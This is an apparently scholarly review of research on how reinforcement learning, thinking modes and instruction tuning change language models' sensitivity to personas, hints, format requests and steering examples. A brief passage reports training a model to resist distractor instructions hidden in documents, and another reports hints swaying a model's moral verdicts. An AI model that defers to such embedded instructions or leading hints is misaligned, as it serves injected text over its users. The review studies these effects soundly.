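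The comparison probably doesn't involve long thinking, because Qwen3-32B was most likely running with its thinking mode off or with too few tokens to finish. It solved only 19 to 29% of the AIME 2024 problems, while a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 42% of the AIME 2025 problems in an experiment described earlier.

### The kindergartener test

To test whether robustness makes models worse at role-play, Oh and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B that they were kindergarteners and gave them MATH-500 problems. A third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged which output sounded more like a kindergartener. It chose Llama's in 50.2% of pairs and Qwen's in 33.0%, and rated the rest as ties.

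This comparison covers only one persona and one pair of models, and it favors the weaker model. A child could not solve most of these problems, so a model that gives up or gets the algebra wrong will sound more like a child than one that solves them. Llama gets about 44% of the problems right and Qwen about 82%, so the result may reflect their difference in mathematical ability more than the effect of RLVR on role-play.

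### One model, trained in several ways

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. Oh and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with similar training budgets. One copy got standard RLVR. Another got their proposed method, PerMix-RLVR, which puts one of 25 personas before each training problem and leaves the reward unchanged. Other copies learned to imitate written solutions (supervised fine-tuning) or a larger model's solutions (distillation).

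The table shows percent accuracy and PSS on MATH-500, which is harder than the training problems. The last column is a role-play score from PersonaGym, which tests, among other things, whether a model keeps to its assigned identity.

| Training | Worst and best persona | Average | PSS | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6 and 46.0 | 42.5 | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Standard RLVR | 34.0 and 49.6 | 46.8 | 0.675 | 3.06 |
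| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0 and 48.6 | 47.1 | 0.818 | 3.41 |
| Supervised, no personas | 30.3 and 37.2 | 34.6 | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Supervised, personas with plain solutions | 33.0 and 35.3 | 34.2 | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| Supervised, personas with solutions in character | 24.8 and 41.2 | 37.4 | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| Distilled from Qwen3-32B, no personas | 37.6 and 48.2 | 45.8 | 0.764 | 3.12 |

(Some PSS values differ slightly from the ratio of the two accuracies shown, possibly because of how the study averaged its runs.)

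Standard RLVR raised PSS by only 0.056, and some of that gain comes from higher accuracy alone. If RLVR had improved the odds of a right answer by the same factor under the worst persona as under the best, accuracy under the worst persona would have reached 31.6%. It actually reached 34.0%, so RLVR improved the odds slightly more under the worst persona than under the best.

The increase is also smaller than the gap between two measurements of what appears to be the same model. Llama 3.1 8B had a PSS of 0.715 in the comparison of released models but 0.619 as the starting point here. The gap may come from differences in the prompt or sampling settings, but it shows that factors other than training can shift the score by about 0.1.

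Supervised fine-tuning, which used no reward, raised PSS more than three times as much as RLVR, mainly by making the model worse under its best persona. The model trained to answer persona prompts with plain solutions had the highest PSS in the table, 0.880. Training a model to imitate answers that ignore personas therefore works better for making it ignore them than rewarding correct answers does. When the model instead imitated solutions written in character, PSS fell slightly below its starting value.

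In one sample problem, each model had to play a kindergartener and find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), which is 3√13.

- **The starting model** refused, explaining that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10.
- **The supervised model** gave a correct, dry derivation with no trace of a child.
- **The RLVR model** began with the same refusal, then changed its mind, counted along a number line and arrived at √117, which it said could not be simplified.
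- **The PerMix model** kept up the child's voice and got help from an imaginary friend, who knew that √117 is 3√13.

Only the supervised model ignored the persona. The RLVR model still wrote like a kindergartener, but the role hurt its answer less. This is a single example that Oh and colleagues chose, but it fits the theory better than the idea that RLVR removes style.

### Why training with personas works better

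PerMix-RLVR had almost the same average accuracy as standard RLVR, but its accuracy with its worst persona was seven points higher. One would expect this from the proof. When the prompts include personas, training rewards correct answers in character but not refusals in character, so it acts directly on the responses that go wrong.

The formula may not account for the whole improvement. Before training, the odds of a right answer were 2.1 times as high under the best persona as under the worst. This ratio was 1.9 after standard RLVR and 1.4 after PerMix-RLVR. Under the formula, it shouldn't change on any single problem. The drop could come from averaging over 500 problems, or the model could have learned something more general, such as not to refuse in character.

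The test may also have been easier than it looks. None of the sixteen test personas appears in the training set, but some are similar to personas that do. For example, the training set includes an "elementary school student", and the test set includes a kindergartener, which was probably the worst persona for the starting model. A better test would leave every childlike persona out of training.

PerMix-RLVR had little or no advantage on other tests. On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, the programming test, standard RLVR lowered PSS from 0.741 to 0.721 and PerMix-RLVR raised it to 0.767. The drop under standard RLVR is less than a percentage point for the worst persona, which is too small to show that RLVR did harm, but there is no sign that any robustness carried over from mathematics to code. On AIME 2024, both methods lowered PSS, but accuracy averaged under 6%, which is too low for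 the score to mean much.

The training was modest compared with that of commercial reasoning models. To save memory, the researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits each and trained only a small set of added weights. They made one pass through GSM8K, with answers capped at 512 tokens. A much longer RLVR run on more varied problems could well have a larger effect.

### Did role-play get worse?

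Standard RLVR lowered role-play consistency from 3.19 to 3.06, and PerMix-RLVR raised it to 3.41. These differences are probably too small for a firm conclusion. Every PersonaGym score in the paper is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each is an average of 32 whole-number ratings, one from each of two judges for each of sixteen personas. If so, standard RLVR lowered the total of the 32 ratings by four points, and PerMix-RLVR raised it by seven.

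Consistency is also only one of five PersonaGym measures. The average over all five rose slightly under standard RLVR, from 2.76 to 2.79. The largest fall was in linguistic habits, which covers tone, jargon and manner of speaking. That score fell from 2.44 to 2.13 under standard RLVR but stayed at 2.44 with PerMix-RLVR. A style filter would probably lower this score, but it is based on just as few ratings.

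The theory doesn't predict any of this. It applies to tasks in which the right answer is the same for every persona. When a model plays a kindergartener, what counts as a good answer depends on the persona, and Oh and colleagues say that role-play falls outside the theory.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model's style?

Other research supports the general idea that reinforcement learning favours the styles that work. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained models from scratch on several collections of mathematics problems, each with its own way of writing solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Within the first pass through the data, the models converged on the format of one collection and nearly stopped using the others, and accuracy rose fastest during the same period. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the other formats with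 little loss of accuracy.

A style can persist through training if it suits some of the problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) took models that could reason in two ways and trained them with reinforcement learning on a mixture of two kinds of problem. Afterward, the models used each way of reasoning roughly as often as the matching kind of problem appeared in the training data. They had learned which approach to use for which problem, in line with the part of the theory that rates a style separately on each problem.

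Real training seems to narrow outputs more than the formula implies. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that the exact solution gives no reason to prefer one right response over another, yet models' responses become less varied after RLVR. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made the first token of the reply more predictable and the replies more alike in meaning and style. This agrees with the finding described earlier that reinforcement learning makes certain openings much more likely.

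It is less clear that RLVR causes most of the narrowing in finished reasoning models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much the final answers of the Olmo 3 models differed in meaning across 16 attempts at the same prompt. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. The Think models lost 62% when they learned to imitate reasoning traces from two other models, and the RLVR stage later restored about 4%.

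The models that kept their diversity solved only 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for the finished Think model, so they may have had less of the kind of reinforcement learning that narrows outputs. Rewards for following instructions preserved 99% of the diversity, while rewards for working code preserved 88%. In the Think models, RLVR made the wording of answers more uniform on nearly all tasks but their meaning slightly more varied, which is roughly what a filter on style would do.

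But a model with little diversity can still be sensitive to its prompt. Diversity measures how much a model's responses differ when the prompt stays the same, and sensitivity measures how much they differ when it changes. A model that always gave one answer to a physicist prompt and a completely different one to a kindergartener prompt would have no diversity but would be very sensitive.

Measuring a model's sensitivity to prompts requires changing the prompt. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), researchers removed hints about the solution method from the prompts. A small trained model kept using a narrow set of solutions on one mathematics task. On a Python task, it solved far fewer problems without the hints, although the researchers had also removed a working example from those prompts.

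### When RLVR makes a model more sensitive

Tang and colleagues used GRPO to train two models that answer questions about images. They trained the models on a single prompt template, then tested them on the same questions in other templates. Before training, changing the template did not affect the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B across seven tests. After training, it lowered the model's average accuracy by 2.9 points, and its accuracy on a test with medical pathology images by 6.7 points. With the changed templates, the trained model scored below the untrained one on five of the seven tests.

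Training on five templates reduced the average loss to 1.1 points. Tang and colleagues' own method, which adds artificial disturbances to the prompt and scores format separately from correctness, almost eliminated it. Like the PerMix-RLVR results, this shows that a model becomes robust to the kinds of variation in its training prompts, and RLVR on a single kind of prompt includes no such variation.

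RLVR can also make a model worse at following a simple style instruction. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with prompts that asked for the answer in a box and a reward that required the box. They then asked the model to put its answer after four hash marks instead. Before training, the model complied 95% of the time. In five training runs with different random seeds, compliance fell by 35, 70, 36 and 74 points in four and rose by 2.5 points in the other.

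In the four runs where compliance fell, almost every reply without the hash marks had a box. Two rewordings of the request gave the same pattern, so the original phrasing did not cause it. When Chang and colleagues accepted answers in any format, requesting a different format from the trained one made almost no difference to accuracy on GSM8K. A test that counted only right answers would therefore have missed that the model had become harder to steer.

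This differs slightly from the mechanism Oh and colleagues propose, because the reward here depended on the format as well as the answer. In a smaller model, SmolLM2, the conflict between formats disappeared when the reward required only a right answer. This suggests that the format requirement caused the conflict, rather than the checking of answers, but it was a single run and the model had seldom followed the requested format in the first place.

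Supervised training can cause the same problem. When the researchers changed only the final marker in 7,377 written solutions, supervised training on them reversed which format the model handled better. OLMo-2 already handled both JSON and XML well, and RLVR on one of these formats hardly affected its use of the other.

With only one run instead of five, Chang and colleagues might have found a drop of 74 points or no drop at all. This variation is a reason for caution about the PerMix experiment, in which Oh and colleagues tested each trained model five times but appear to have trained it only once.

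### The reward decides what a model learns to ignore

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to deliberately teach a model to disregard text. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to resist distractor instructions, which are commands inside material the model is supposed to work on, such as a document to summarize. The training raised the model's score from 60.0 to 75.5 on one version of the distractor test. Its scores on two standard instruction-following tests stayed the same or improved slightly, so it had not just become less responsive to instructions in general.

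RLVR may do little to change how a model responds to a cue that the reward doesn't single out. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) examines what makes Llama and OLMo models rely on a passage in the prompt. During supervised fine-tuning, the models came to favour passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. Preference training strengthened or weakened these tendencies, depending on its data, and RLVR mostly left their direction unchanged.

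Habits a model learns during reinforcement learning may also be easy to override. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained mainly on mathematics did poorly on other kinds of questions, largely because of how it formatted its final answers. Adding one line to the prompt raised its average accuracy on those questions from 43.8% to 49.8%, without further training.

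## Does the thinking itself weaken the prompt's influence?

The cleanest test, as with the personas discussed earlier, uses one model whose thinking can be turned on and off. The experimenter gives it the same pair of prompts in both modes and measures how much its answers change from one prompt to the other in each mode. Because both modes use the same weights, any difference between them must come from the thinking rather than the training.

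The on/off test has its own problems. Turning thinking off may not fully stop the reasoning, since models often reason in the reply instead, as Lei and colleagues found in *Thinking Inertia*. Models can also think very little when thinking is on. And a difference between the two settings shows only how much the thinking matters, not how it works.

One possibility is re-derivation, in which the model works out the answer from the facts of the question, so different prompts lead to different reasoning but the same answer. This should protect the model from cues unrelated to the facts, at least on questions it can solve, and make it respond *more* when the facts change.

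Another possibility is that the thinking outweighs the prompt. The model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a short cue in the prompt may have little influence compared with them. In the factorisation given at the start, p(y | x, z) would then depend mostly on z. If so, the model should respond less to everything in the prompt, relevant or not, and the effect should grow with the length of the thinking.

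The model may also lean toward an answer as soon as it has read the prompt, and keep leaning that way whatever it writes afterward. This could explain why thinking makes no difference. If a cue doesn't affect the early leaning, the model will look robust with thinking on or off, and if it does, the cue's effect will remain after thinking. An early leaning can't explain why a model would be steadier with thinking on than off, because it is present in both modes.

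### Moral judgments in both modes

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with thinking on and three times with it off, and took the majority verdict for each mode. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a model with thinking off had little chance to reason first.

Twenty of the scenarios came from ten cases, each written in two ways. Another thirty came from ten cases, each in three versions that differed in a personal detail such as nationality, religion or criminal history. Madur counted a case as inconsistent if its versions did not all get the same verdict.

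| Model | Same verdict for both paraphrases, off and on | Inconsistent across personal details, off and on | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.00 and 0.90 | 0.30 and 0.10 | 912 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 2,639 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 532 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 33 |

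(Gemini's "off" setting was again minimal thinking.)

Each model was tested on only ten paraphrased pairs. Across the five models, 48 of 50 pairs got matching verdicts with thinking off and 46 with thinking on. The models were already so consistent without thinking that there was almost no room for improvement, so this result provides little evidence about any of the routes. It does show that these models can handle a paraphrase of a moral question without thinking.

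The fall in inconsistency looks more promising, but it amounts to two cases for DeepSeek and one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Madur recommends thinking as a sensible default where fairness matters, but even if no case got worse in any model, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The changes also aren't independent, because the models judged the same ten cases. A different verdict isn't always a mistake either, since a person's criminal history may be relevant to some decisions.

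If the fall is real, the length of the thinking doesn't seem to explain it. GPT-5.5 averaged 84 thinking tokens (a few sentences) and Qwen more than thirty times as many, yet both improved by one case. Re-derivation fits somewhat better, since a model could apply the same principle to each version, but the study doesn't test this.

Thinking changed a model's verdict on 1 to 9% of scenarios and the ethical framework it named as its basis on 9 to 19%. The framework had more room to change, because the models chose from six frameworks but only two verdicts. It also varied more when the mode stayed the same, on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios across three repeats, compared with 0 to 7 for the verdict. The larger change in frameworks therefore doesn't show that the models settled on a verdict early and then found new reasons for it.

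Re-deriving the answer might also lead different models to the same one. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed with thinking off, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with thinking on. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so some of the disagreement would likely disappear on any second measurement. With thinking on, the models also disagreed on four of the 79 scenarios where they had all agreed before, and overall agreement hardly changed.

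### Telling cases apart and being readier to act

Suppose two models must judge whether a tool would help. The first answers yes in 90% of the cases where the tool would help and 50% of the cases where it wouldn't. For the second, the figures are 50% and 10%. If both kinds of case are equally common, each model is right 70% of the time. They are equally good at telling the cases apart, but the first answers yes too often and the second too rarely.

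Signal-detection theory measures these two things separately. If H is the rate of acting when one should and F is the rate of acting when one shouldn't, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. Both imaginary models have a d′ of 1.28, but c is −0.64 for the eager one and +0.64 for the reluctant one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, call d′ sensitivity and c the criterion. "Discrimination" is a clearer name for d′ here, because prompt sensitivity means something else.

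Their test has 1,880 questions about whether a tool is a wise choice in some situation. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, so a change of a few words should reverse the answer. A rule gives each question a score ΔU for how much closer the tool brings things to normal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

Here v is how far the room is from normal and m is the change the tool makes. For a very dry room (v = −2) and a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture, ΔU is 2. For a dangerously wet room (v = 3), it is −2. Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's answers:

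P(yes) = σ(a · (ΔU − τ))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The slope a measures discrimination. The criterion τ is the score at which the model says yes half the time, so a high τ means a reluctant model.

They ran ten models with thinking off and on. With thinking off, the models had at most eight tokens for a one-word answer. Thinking significantly improved discrimination in the four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but in none of the six larger ones. Qwen3-1.7B changed the most, with its slope rising from 0.04 to 0.42. With thinking off, its fitted yes-rates for a tool that helps by two steps and one that harms by two steps differed by at most 4 points. With thinking on, they were about 60% and 22%.

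For example, with thinking off, Qwen3.5-4B approved of using a hotplate on both very cold and very hot food. With thinking on, it wrote that heating hot food would make it hotter, and it rejected the hotplate in that case. This looks like re-derivation, and it made the model respond more to the prompt. If the model's own text had simply outweighed the prompt, changing "cold" to "hot" should have mattered less.

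The larger models still had room to improve, since fine-tuning on the correct answers roughly doubled the slope for Qwen3-8B. But thinking slightly lowered the slope in four of the six larger models, so there is no sign that re-derivation helped them distinguish the cases.

In several of them, thinking changed the criterion instead. The table shows the six models that Dong and colleagues also tested with reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" The last column estimates how much a model's criterion reflects a preference for the word "No".

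| Model | Discrimination, off and on | Criterion, off and on | Preference for "No", thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56 and 0.66 | 2.87 and 1.91 | 3.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 and 0.53 | 2.78 and 1.69 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 and 0.61 | 2.86 and 1.99 | 3.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 and 0.51 | 2.36 and 2.07 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.57 and 0.53 | 2.67 and 1.57 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.58 and 0.51 | 0.14 and 0.40 | 0.41 |

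The criterion fell significantly in Qwen3-8B and the three Qwen3.5 models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the fitted yes-rate rose from 41% to 56% for a tool that helps by two steps, and from 7% to 13% for one that harms by two steps. Dong and colleagues describe this as a move toward acting.

Judging by the last column, thinking may have weakened a habit of saying "No" rather than made the models more willing to act. With thinking off, the Qwen3.5 models mostly answered "No" both when asked whether using the tool was wise and when asked whether it was a mistake, so rewording the question reversed their advice. Turning thinking on lowered the criterion by about one unit in the four models with the strongest preference for "No" and changed it little in the two with the weakest. A weaker habit would make their answers more robust to wording, but six models from one developer are a small sample. The comparison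 of thinking modes also used only the original wording, so asking the reversed questions with thinking on would show whether this reading is right.

### A blind spot that survives thinking

*Trust, but Don't Verify*, mentioned earlier for its finding about impossible statistics, tests a case where checking the facts ought to help. A model reads a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, and then gives its own estimate. The study measures how far one source, usually an analyst, pulls the estimate away from the others:

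influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

If the others average 82% and the analyst reports 49%, a model that settles on 65.5% gives an influence of 0.5.

In one version, the analyst reports that a company keeps 75% of its customers, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, not 0.06. When the researchers showed the models this claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 always spotted the problem, and Qwen3 32B spotted it 95% of the time.

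In the chat, where the analyst disagreed with everyone else, impossible and valid statistics differed in influence by at most 0.03, averaged over three subjects. This held for each of these models, with or without thinking. The models could have done the arithmetic while thinking, but they seldom did. When the interval was impossible, Opus questioned the figure in 15% of its reasoning traces and Sonnet in 29%. Even in those traces, Opus endorsed the analyst 65% of the time and Sonnet 48%.

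A model would produce this pattern if it leaned early toward whichever source sounds rigorous, or if it had no leaning and just didn't check. Either way, thinking doesn't guarantee that a model will re-derive the answer, even when it can.

Thinking also made three of the four models respond more to how the analyst presented the claim. The gap in influence between a well-documented claim and a bare number rose from 0.11 to 0.24 in Qwen, from 0.48 to 0.53 in Sonnet and from 0.48 to 0.50 in Opus, and fell from 0.35 to 0.33 in Haiku. Qwen's gap widened because bare numbers influenced it less, which is arguably better judgment, whereas thinking that outweighed the prompt would have narrowed the gap.

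The study's measurements of Qwen's internal state could be mistaken for evidence that thinking outweighs the prompt. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from that state whether the analyst's methodology was suitable or nonsensical. Given one example of each, the classifier ranked them correctly 83% of the time at the end of the prompt but only 64% of the time after the thinking. Although the cue had partly faded from the internal state, the model's estimates depended more on a closely related cue with thinking on than with it off. Thinking can preserve a cue's influence because once the model has written that the analyst is the most rigorous source, later steps can use that statement instead of the prompt.

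### First guesses

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, measured which answers models favored before reasoning. They closed the thinking block at the start, asked for an answer, and repeated this 64 times per question. They then compared these answers with the one the model gave after thinking normally. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

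On hard mathematics, the models rarely kept their first guess. The most common guess was right on 3% of the AIME 2024 problems for R1 and on none for the other two models. After thinking, the three models solved 77%, 73% and 63% of the problems.

The guess did affect how long the models thought. Thinking was 21 to 43% longer, depending on the model and test, in the half of the questions where the guesses were further from the final answer. In the cases that Dang and colleagues examined more closely, the models took about as long to reach a first answer whether the guess was near or far, and the extra length came from rechecking afterward. This is evidence against the explanation that harder questions caused both the bad guesses and the longer thinking.

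To change the guesses, the researchers fine-tuned the distilled model on statements about how many times a letter appears in a word, then asked it about the same words. Training on false statements made its thinking 28% longer than training on unrelated false statements did, and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. Training on true statements shortened thinking by 31% and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. So a guess can sometimes affect the final answer, at least on a simple task. However, this experiment changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show that a cue in the prompt would have the same effect.

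Dang and colleagues also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the distilled model reached a first answer. The thinking after that point shrank by 31 to 54%, with little or no loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024, the model had written about 5,000 tokens on average by then, and the question was still affecting how it continued. In a letter-counting task, the model's attention to the question was more than four times as high when it started to recheck as at other times.

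This counts against the simplest form of outweighing, in which the prompt matters less as the text gets longer. It fits with Rodionov and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text in the prompt makes a model recheck less, even well into its thinking. But the question is the part of the prompt a model needs most. A passing remark from a professor could still lose influence while the question keeps it, and Dang and colleagues didn't test that.

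### Likely to succeed from the first step

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's chance of success changes as it reasons. They split each response into steps, had the model continue 50 times from each step, and counted how many continuations reached the right answer.

Du and colleagues compared both modes only in Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. With thinking off, 24% of its responses had a chance of success above 50% at every step, including the first. With thinking on, the figure was 61%. To save computation, they left out the longest 19% of the thinking responses, which probably included many where the model was struggling. Even if none of the omitted responses met this standard, the figure would still be 49%.

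Du and colleagues conclude that thinking leads to more problems being "effectively solved before the response begins". Each continuation included fresh thinking, so their measure shows only that the model will reliably reach the answer if it keeps working. If fifty continuations reach the same answer, the model may have worked it out again each time rather than already leaning toward it.

In Dang and colleagues' study, models' forced guesses were almost always wrong on competition problems that the same models usually solved after thinking. Re-derivation is therefore the better explanation for hard mathematics. The explanation is less clear for easy problems, which a model may well be able to answer at once. These made up a third of the problems in Du and colleagues' comparison.

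Early leanings seem to matter more when the answer is a matter of opinion. Du and colleagues gave the same small model, with thinking on, 100 anecdotes in which online readers had largely agreed that the author behaved badly. When a hint suggested that the author had done nothing wrong, the share of answers saying so rose from 37% to 95%.

The hint also reduced the share of responses with at least one thinking step that shifted the chance of the final answer by more than ten points, from 58% to 15%. In most cases, the hint seems to have settled the answer near the start, and the thinking didn't change it. The same ambiguity applies, though, because the model could reread the hint and defer to it in every continuation. Du and colleagues also didn't run this test with thinking off, so we don't know whether the hint would have had more influence without thinking.

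### An experiment that could separate the routes

None of these studies isolates a single route. Rodionov and colleagues came close when they placed the same partial reasoning after different prompts, but they measured whether the model stopped and how confident it was, not which answer it gave.

A fuller version would collect a model's thinking with and without a hint, then combine each prompt with each piece of thinking. The results might look like these invented figures for how often the model gives the hinted answer:

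| | Thinking written without the hint | Thinking written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 5% | 35% |
| Prompt with the hint | 10% | 40% |

Here the hint adds 30 points through the thinking and 5 points directly, for a total of 35. Suppose the same hint adds 50 points with thinking off. Thinking would then have reduced the hint's total effect from 50 points to 35, and its direct effect from 50 points to 5.

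The experimenter could test whether length alone caused the drop by replacing the thinking with irrelevant text of the same length. If the direct effect stayed near 5 points, length alone would explain the drop. If it went back up to about 50, the content of the thinking must have mattered.

The experimenter could also stop the thinking every few hundred tokens and force an answer, with and without the hint. If the answers differed at first and then converged, the thinking would be reducing the hint's influence. If they stayed different throughout, the hint would have influenced the model early on and the thinking would not have reduced that influence.

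## Does other post-training make models harder to steer?

Instruction tuning, preference training and character training push a model toward preferred answers and might leave it less able to give other answers on request. Reasoning models usually go through much of this training too, so it could explain some of the apparent effect of reasoning. For example, Oh and colleagues link low persona sensitivity to RLVR, but in their controlled experiment, supervised training reduced persona sensitivity more than RLVR did.

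Comparisons of models before and after training show that post-training can make a model harder to steer, but it is less clear how much ordinary post-training does this. Character training may make some commercial models resist personas, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Eliciting a skill and conveying a new pattern

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples. Capability elicitation uses them to get a model to apply a skill it already has, such as translation. In-context steering uses them to give the model information it couldn't otherwise have, such as how a particular person answers survey questions, and the model has to set aside its usual answer.

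The formula given earlier for personas built from biographical facts also suggests why training might preserve the first use and damage the second. Suppose each example triples the odds of an unusual pattern compared with the model's default. A base model that starts at odds of 1 to 10 will favour the pattern after three examples (27 to 10). If post-training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 10,000, the model will still rarely follow the pattern after three examples, and will need nine to favour it. But when the examples show a skill the model already uses by default, strengthening that default does no harm.

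To test this, Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many of them, the model predicts one person's opinions or preferences. In others, it estimates an unknown distribution from a few numbers. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, varying the number of examples in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned models, they tried three prompt layouts and kept the best result.

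| Effect of instruction tuning on accuracy | Fell | No significant change | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need steering (76 comparisons) | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Tests of general skills (24 comparisons) | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(The counts in each row add up to one less than the stated total.)

Two of the seven rises were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction-tuned models already learn in training. The models answered directly after the examples, so thinking can't explain the falls.

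### Lower accuracy and overconfidence

Accuracy did not fall uniformly. On the five multiple-choice tasks for which Sorensen and colleagues list every model's accuracy, the average across the three model families was 42.6% for the base models and 42.7% for the instruction-tuned ones.

The models' probabilities got much worse on the same tasks. In one of them, a model sees how a person answered up to 21 questions from the World Values Survey and predicts the next answer. Instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so the typical p fell from 22% to 1.7%. The instruction-tuned model had become overconfident. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the base model.

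This would matter a lot for simulating a survey but very little for finding only the likeliest answer. Both measures also cover only prompts with examples, so an instruction-tuned model could score badly because its guesses without examples were worse, even if it learned as much from the examples as the base model did.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: defaults too strong for examples to override, too much training on tasks with a single right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks. They leave testing these explanations to future work.

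### Training on tasks with many valid answers

Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, fine-tunes a base model on sequences that contain a task description followed by several examples in random order. The model is trained to predict only the outputs. For the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For each later output, it does best by learning from the earlier ones. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has only the examples to learn from.

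This training mostly preserved the base model's steerability on tasks from sources outside the training data. Accuracy matched the base model's in ten of fifteen comparisons, was higher in three and lower in two. Loss improved in fourteen of the fifteen.

The trained models also gave much more varied answers. When asked 100 times for something that fits a description, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. However, Spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, scoring about the same as base models.

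Much of the damage from instruction tuning seems reversible. When the researchers applied their method to instruction-tuned models instead of base models, it cut the average loss on the multiple-choice tasks by more than half. The resulting models did slightly better than the untouched base models.

### Training a model toward one side

Released base and instruction-tuned models differ in many ways, so Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained their own models and varied one thing at a time.

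The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, including individualism versus collectivism and tolerance of uncertainty versus a wish for structure. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each side of a dimension. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each side of each dimension, for a total of twelve runs per model. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

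At each stage of training, they measured three things:

- **Default:** how often the model chooses the favoured side when the prompt mentions no perspective.
- **Steerability:** how often the model follows an instruction to answer from a given perspective. A question counts only if the model follows the instruction for both sides.
- **Recognition:** how often the model can tell which answer expresses a given perspective. Again, it has to be right for both sides.

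These are the averages for Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The last column shows the effect of a second round of training, described below.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the favoured side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default shifted early in the first pass through the data. Steerability fell almost as quickly, reaching 27% after 48 training steps, or about a tenth of a pass. When steering failed, the models chose the favoured side whatever the instruction. The results were nearly the same for work and family, so the models had not just memorised answers about particular topics. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern.

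### How training pressure matters

Dierking and colleagues also trained models on preferences in two ways, using reinforcement learning with a reward model and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. In both, they varied the training pressure λ, which is 1/β, where β is the penalty in the earlier formula for RLVR. As in that formula, ideal training multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded side, here by at least e^(λΔ), where Δ is the smallest reward gap between an answer on one side and an answer on the other. For a gap of 0.01, this minimum is about 1.2 when λ is 20 and about 22,000 when λ is 1,000. Strong pressure can therefore turn a small majority among the people who rate answers into a firm default. With λ at 1,000, Llama models trained on simulated ratings that split 75 to 25 chose the majority's side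 on 93% of questions, about as often as with unanimous ratings (92%). With a 55 to 45 split, they did so on 70%.

As with RLVR, the formula applies only to prompts like those in training, so it gives no reason to expect that a model with a new default will stop following requests for the opposite.

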